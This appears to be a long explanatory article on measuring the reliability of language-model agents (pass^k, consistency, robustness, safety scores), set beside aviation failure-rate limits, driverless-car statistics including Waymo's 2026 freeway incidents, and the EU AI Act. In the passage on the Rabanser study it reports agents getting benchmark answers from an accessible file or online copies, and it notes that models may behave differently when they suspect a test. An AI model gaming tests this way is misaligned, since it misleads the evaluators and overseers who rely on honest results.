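For a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. They can't get the same answer from the benchmark's average success rate. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on 75% of tasks and 0.8 on the other 25%. Its mean success rate is 0.35, and its pass^3 is

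$$0.75 \times 0.2^3 + 0.25 \times 0.8^3 = 0.134$$

Cubing the mean gives only 0.043, which is too low. Estimating pass@3 from the mean gives 0.73, which is too high, since the true value is 0.61. Nearly all of the agent's pass^3 comes from the easy quarter of the tasks, and the mean doesn't show that those tasks exist.

The figure of 0.043, or $0.35^3$, is the chance that the agent completes three different tasks drawn at random from a large pool, as when three customers each bring one. pass^3 is the chance of three successes when the same task comes up three times, as it might for an agent that prepares the same report every night. A company whose customers bring different tasks would therefore be too optimistic if it used the benchmark's pass^k to predict how often the agent will serve k of them without a failure.

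### What more runs can and can't fix

Repeating each task makes a benchmark's average more precise, but only up to a point. Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of uncertainty. If an evaluator draws $M$ tasks at random from a larger population and runs each one $n$ times, the variance of the measured success rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{Mn}$$

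Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success probability $p$ across tasks. The first term is the uncertainty from which tasks were included in the benchmark, and the second is the uncertainty from randomness within each run. More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

For the agent with success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, $\tau^2$ is 0.0675 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.16. The formula then gives these standard errors:

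| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | 26 | 9.4 |
| 26 | 5 | 130 | 6.2 |
| 26 | 100 | 2,600 | 5.2 |
| 130 | 1 | 130 | 4.2 |

An evaluator who can do 130 runs and wants only the mean should use 130 different tasks. Repeating tasks is worthwhile for measuring how consistently the agent completes each one.

Like repeated episodes on one level, repeated runs of a task don't count as separate tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found that treating the runs as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3. If the evaluator cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, variation between tasks no longer adds to the standard error, and more runs can make the average as precise as needed, though they can't correct for an unrepresentative set of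 tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu also compared a language model before and after further reinforcement learning, on about 500 business tasks from the Thinkingbox benchmark. The mean success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five business areas. The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant with five attempts per task and almost vanished with 20, while estimated pass^k improved more noticeably. The training seems to have made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already complete sometimes, without enabling it to complete many new ones.

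In banking support, the mean success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the measured rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those declines were probably noise, since only 46 of the 97 changes in either direction were statistically significant.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Success rates, however often an evaluator repeats the test, describe only one aspect of an agent's behavior. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and other systems where failures are dangerous, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve measures for language-model agents, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

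| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs of a task agree in outcome, types of action, order of actions, and cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both |
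| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Each robustness measure is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If an agent completes 60% of tasks normally and 48% when someone rewords the instructions, it scores 0.8. The combined predictability measure is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that is 90% confident and fails has a squared gap of 0.81 on that task.

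The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that may require browsing the web, running code and reading files. They also handled airline customers in τ-bench, where a run succeeds if the booking database ends in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

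Each agent attempted every task five times. To test robustness, the researchers had a language model write five versions of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. They changed the names and formats of the data that tools returned, and they made tool calls fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. A language model then checked the records for rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission.

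### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The study's main finding was that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of new models, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, predictability and robustness) rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, covers the same 15 models. According to its notes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. None of this evidence covers models released since May 2026.

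Agents that could complete a task often did not complete it on every run. They tended to choose similar types of action on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs.

Rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others, especially on GAIA, where misreading a question can send an agent on a different search. Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats. The fault test was mild, though, because only about 2% of tool calls end in an error the agent has to handle. The paper's code makes 20% of calls fail but automatically retries each one up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success.

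Newer models were better at judging their overall success rate, but not always better at telling which tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, most models' confidence scores were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, so they would have been little help in deciding which refunds to check.

The researchers also found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers from a file they had access to, and that some agents looked up copies of the benchmark online. The researchers blocked both routes in the final version of the study. Repeated runs wouldn't have exposed the problem, because an agent that looks up the answer every time performs consistently.

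### Consistent failure also scores 1

The measure of whether outcomes agree uses the agent's success rate $\hat p$ on each task:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = (2\hat p - 1)^2$$

With five runs, a task's outcome consistency is 1 if the agent succeeds in all five or none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four or one, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three or two. An agent that fails every task every time therefore gets a perfect score. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. An agent that completes 50.3% has the lowest, at 0.55.

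This is a reasonable way to measure repeatability, which Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate from ability. But it makes trends in reliability and accuracy harder to compare. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from zero to 50%, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, and it returns to 1 only when the agent always succeeds. Reliability may therefore look flat while agents are becoming more useful. This could also partly explain why small models seem so consistent. pass^k doesn't have this flaw, because it is zero for an agent that always fails.

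Five runs also make an agent look more consistent than it is. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but over many five-run tests it would average 0.2, because the runs sometimes agree by chance. An earlier version of the measure understated consistency by giving zero to any task with mixed results. Princeton corrected this after four readers pointed it out.

### Why safety stays out of the overall score

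Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the reliability average because good results elsewhere could hide rare disasters. They recommend a hard constraint against any decline in safety. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The safety score is itself an average, however:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

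Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for the most serious. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a most serious violation, such as destroying data, in 1% of tasks. A company would be unlikely to regard the two agents as equally safe. The number of violations at each level, which the paper also reports, is more useful.

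The test is also too small to rule out rare violations. Even if none of the 130 runs had a violation, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2.3% on the violation rate, or about 11% if violations depend on which of the 26 tasks the agent is doing.

### Would a more capable agent simply be reliable?

One objection to the study is that reliability will improve on its own as models improve, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, but they reply that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making benchmarks harder. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as F and G do.

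On the dashboard, accuracy is a useful but imperfect guide to reliability. The four most accurate agents also have the four highest overall reliability scores, but two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 62.2% have the same reliability score, 0.80.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several routes to a solution may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users drop or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose. That is sensible, but the overall score then means different things in different applications, so the individual measures will usually be more informative.

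The results may also depend on the software that connected each model to its tools, because the study used only one program for each benchmark. The researchers also turned off random word choice where possible, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

### What repeated runs leave out

pass^k doesn't measure how an agent would do on the hardest tasks it could meet, and it counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as the same failure.

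Agarwal, Das and colleagues looked for weaknesses in a customer-support agent by interfering partway through its tasks, for example by corrupting account data or making a tool return an error. The most damaging change, to a tool call while the agent was filing a dispute, lowered its chance of success by 80 percentage points. Even without interference, the agent succeeded in only three of eight attempts when the researchers restarted the refund task from an intermediate point, although it had completed the whole task in at least 14 of 16 earlier runs. With only eight attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate after restarting is wide, from 14% to 69%.

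Agents can also struggle when conditions change during a task. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) built a grid game in which an agent has to collect keys and leave through a door. The agent sees only nearby squares, sometimes wrongly, and has to work out hidden rules while hazards spread and its movements become less reliable. None of the five models won more than half of its games, even on the smallest grid.

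The best model varied with grid size, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka take as a sign that different strategies suit different conditions. But each model played only 50 games per size, so a success rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. On the smallest grid, the top model won just one more game than each of the two models tied for second. The low success rates are therefore stronger evidence than the changes in ranking.

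*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, examines the difficulties of auditing AI systems. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test than they do in real use, which would add to these difficulties.

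## Failure-rate targets in aviation and driverless cars

Aircraft designers work to limits on how often a failure may occur, and these limits are stricter for failures that cause more harm. Benchmarks for language-model agents measure how often an agent fails, but they don't usually set a limit.

US regulations require any catastrophic failure of a large airplane's systems to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) attaches numbers to this phrase and others like it in its guidance to manufacturers. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these approximate limits:

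| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress to passengers, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion |

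Each level of harm has its own limit, so a manufacturer can't make up for a high rate of catastrophic failures by reducing minor ones. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use for language-model agents allows this trade-off.

The aviation limits are failure probabilities, not worst-case guarantees, so a catastrophe remains possible. The FAA aims for any given catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody should expect it to happen during the combined working lives of all airplanes of one type.

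The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each way a catastrophe could happen, not to the airplane as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains it as a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together, divided among an assumed 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident. If an airplane type flies 60 million hours in total, a failure exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever happening. If all 100 failures were at the limit, the expected number of accidents would be six.

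### Per hour or per demand

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has two sets of limits. One set caps the probability that a system fails when needed, and applies to systems that act rarely, such as an emergency shutdown that operates no more than once a year. The other caps dangerous failures per hour, and applies to systems that act often or continuously.

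| Safety integrity level | Failures per demand, below | Dangerous failures per hour, below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. A shutdown system that fails on one demand in 10,000 fails about once in 90 million hours if demands come once a year, but once in 10,000 hours if they come every hour. A figure therefore can't be interpreted without its unit. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, give the requirement for level 4 as a probability below 1 in 100,000 without saying whether they mean per hour or per demand.

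### Why testing alone can't show one in a billion

By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one per billion flight hours would require 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A hundred airplanes flying day and night would need about 3,400 years to log that many hours.

Engineers support claims of such low failure rates by combining higher rates that they can measure. Suppose a control system has two independent channels, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. An engineer can check each channel's rate with 300,000 hours of testing, spread over many copies.

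The result depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If one failure in a hundred disables both channels at once, the combined rate rises to about one in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit. Hidden failures also raise the rate. If one channel's failures are discovered only at inspections every 1,000 hours, there is on average a 0.5% chance that that channel has already failed, and the combined rate is about one in 20 million hours, 50 times the limit.

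The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for single causes that could produce several failures, and to eliminate hidden failures where practical. With narrow exceptions, it also rejects any design in which one failure would cause a catastrophe, whatever the calculated rate, because it doesn't accept that a single failure can be extremely improbable. It generally considers a calculation insufficient by itself because the assumptions and data behind it are uncertain.

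Software is harder still, because it doesn't wear out at a rate anyone can measure on a test bench. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all its possible states. Manufacturers can instead use development assurance, in which they write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This work has to be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse effects.

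A learned component fits this process badly. An engineer can write the requirement "never enter a closed lane", but can't list every arrangement of cones, signs and flashing lights that closes one. A reviewer also can't match a neural network's weights to individual requirements. A network may also fail on every scene of a certain kind, so its failure rate depends on how often such scenes occur, which the designer may not know.

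Redundancy also helps less with neural networks. A second copy of the same network will make the same mistake, and even a different network might, as happened in Ruderman and colleagues' mazes. A backup that works on another principle, such as a simple rule for braking when a radar detects an obstacle, is less likely to fail at the same time as the network.

### The miles needed to compare deaths

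Driverless cars show how far testing can go when failures are somewhat more common. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to compare driverless cars with human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

In the easiest test they consider, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the human one. This figure again comes from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

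A perfect record is unlikely, however, so they also asked how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate an improvement. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate per mile and $\lambda_1$ is the cars' true rate, the number of miles needed for an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence is

$$n = \lambda_1 \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 95% and the 80%.

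The US death rate has risen since 2013, and was about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024. The table repeats the calculations with that rate:

| Goal | Deaths, 2013 rate | Deaths, 2024 rate | Reported injuries, 2013 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 250 million | 3.9 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 8.0 billion | 125 million |
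| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 10 billion | 161 million |

Updating the rate makes little difference to the mileage required. The size of the improvement matters much more, because the calculation squares the gap between the two rates. Showing a 5% improvement on the 2013 death rate would take 215 billion miles.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats the human rate as known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013, partly because cars became safer, and that many injuries go unreported. They concluded that test driving alone couldn't show before release that a developer's cars were safe. They recommended other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

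### What 271 million miles can show

At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo gathered almost all of this evidence by operating a taxi service, so it came after release, as Kalra and Paddock expected.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and adjusts the comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which a Waymo car, moving or stopped in traffic, makes contact with another vehicle, a person or an object, regardless of fault.

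| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The mileage is easily enough to support the claim about injuries. The figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected from human drivers over the same distance, a difference too large to be due to chance.

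A biased benchmark could explain part of the reduction. Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but Waymo says nobody has good data on how many miles they drive.

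The 82% reduction is also an average over different kinds of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes, which made up almost half of Waymo's total, fell by only 48%. The reduction also ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The results pool several years of software versions, because dividing the miles among versions would make each comparison less precise. A new version could therefore be worse than the average for some time before this was visible in the total.

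Evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the 2024 national rate, human drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, but it doesn't report deaths separately. If none of the three was fatal, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.10 per 100 million miles, just below the human rate. With one death, it would be about 1.75, well above the human rate.

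Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Suppose its cars have 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. In 525 million miles, about twice Waymo's present total, human drivers would have about 6.3 deaths, so two or fewer for Waymo would be a statistically significant improvement. Waymo would have about an 87% chance of getting that result. RAND's much higher figure of 11 billion miles was based on a much smaller improvement.

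Simulations provide some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that it avoids many of the mistakes that kill people now. But the simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't detect fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

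Before releasing a new version, Waymo relies on a safety case, an organized argument, supported by analysis and tests, that the remaining risk is reasonable. It uses its crash record as a check afterward rather than as proof that the version is safe enough to release. This approach resembles the FAA's.

### Closed lanes in November 2026

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

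On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else it offered them.

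The cars had failed in this way before. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) describes seven Waymo cars driving between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area on May 18. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles and changed the software. In its recall filing, Waymo said the cars might fail to recognize a construction zone, or might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, and within four months the cars were entering construction zones again.

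On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that both cover its entire fleet, now 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the next day that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of an officer, and Waymo had already finished the software update to fix it.

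These failures are compatible with the good crash record, partly because the record doesn't measure them. Waymo's comparison uses a human benchmark for surface streets and excludes freeways, where the company says it has driven only a limited distance. The comparison also counts crashes and injuries, so a car that drives at speed past road workers without hitting anyone adds to the miles driven but not to the crash count. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no crashes or injuries.

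Even if the incidents had caused injuries, the average would barely have changed. If Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes 20 times and injured someone every time, adding those 20 crashes to the 183 in its record would have lowered the overall reduction from 82% to 80%. The relevant figure for road workers is the chance that a car arriving at their closure will drive into it.

The incidents also show how failures cluster. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day and three on another, presumably because they all ran the same software. Clustering puts a road crew in more danger than the average rate suggests, because several cars may enter the same closure.

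A fix that works in testing may not cover a new variation of the problem. Federal investigators are examining a similar concern about Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. The Straits Times reports that most of these cases happened after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy.

Under rules adopted in April 2026, California's DMV can restrict a fleet in particular conditions. It barred Waymo from freeways but let its service on surface streets continue. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. The DMV hasn't cited the crash record as its reason for letting city service continue, but the decision fits the evidence, since the cars failed repeatedly on freeways and have a good record on city streets.

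The freeway ban on Waymo's cars has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but the California DMV's announcement didn't specify an acceptable failure rate. On December 3, another state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, voted unanimously to let driverless taxis serve airports that consent, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026).

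### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who can borrow money. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup systems. The article also calls for measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

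Article 15 requires developers to state the system's accuracy and the measure they used, which could be a mean. It sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require a tail average, a worst-environment score or a certificate. Article 9 comes closer to an engineering target, because it requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. But developers choose the thresholds to suit the system's purpose, and the article has nothing like the FAA's scale of limits for different levels of harm.

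Neither article applies directly to most AI in cars and airplanes, which the Act leaves largely to existing vehicle and aviation safety laws.
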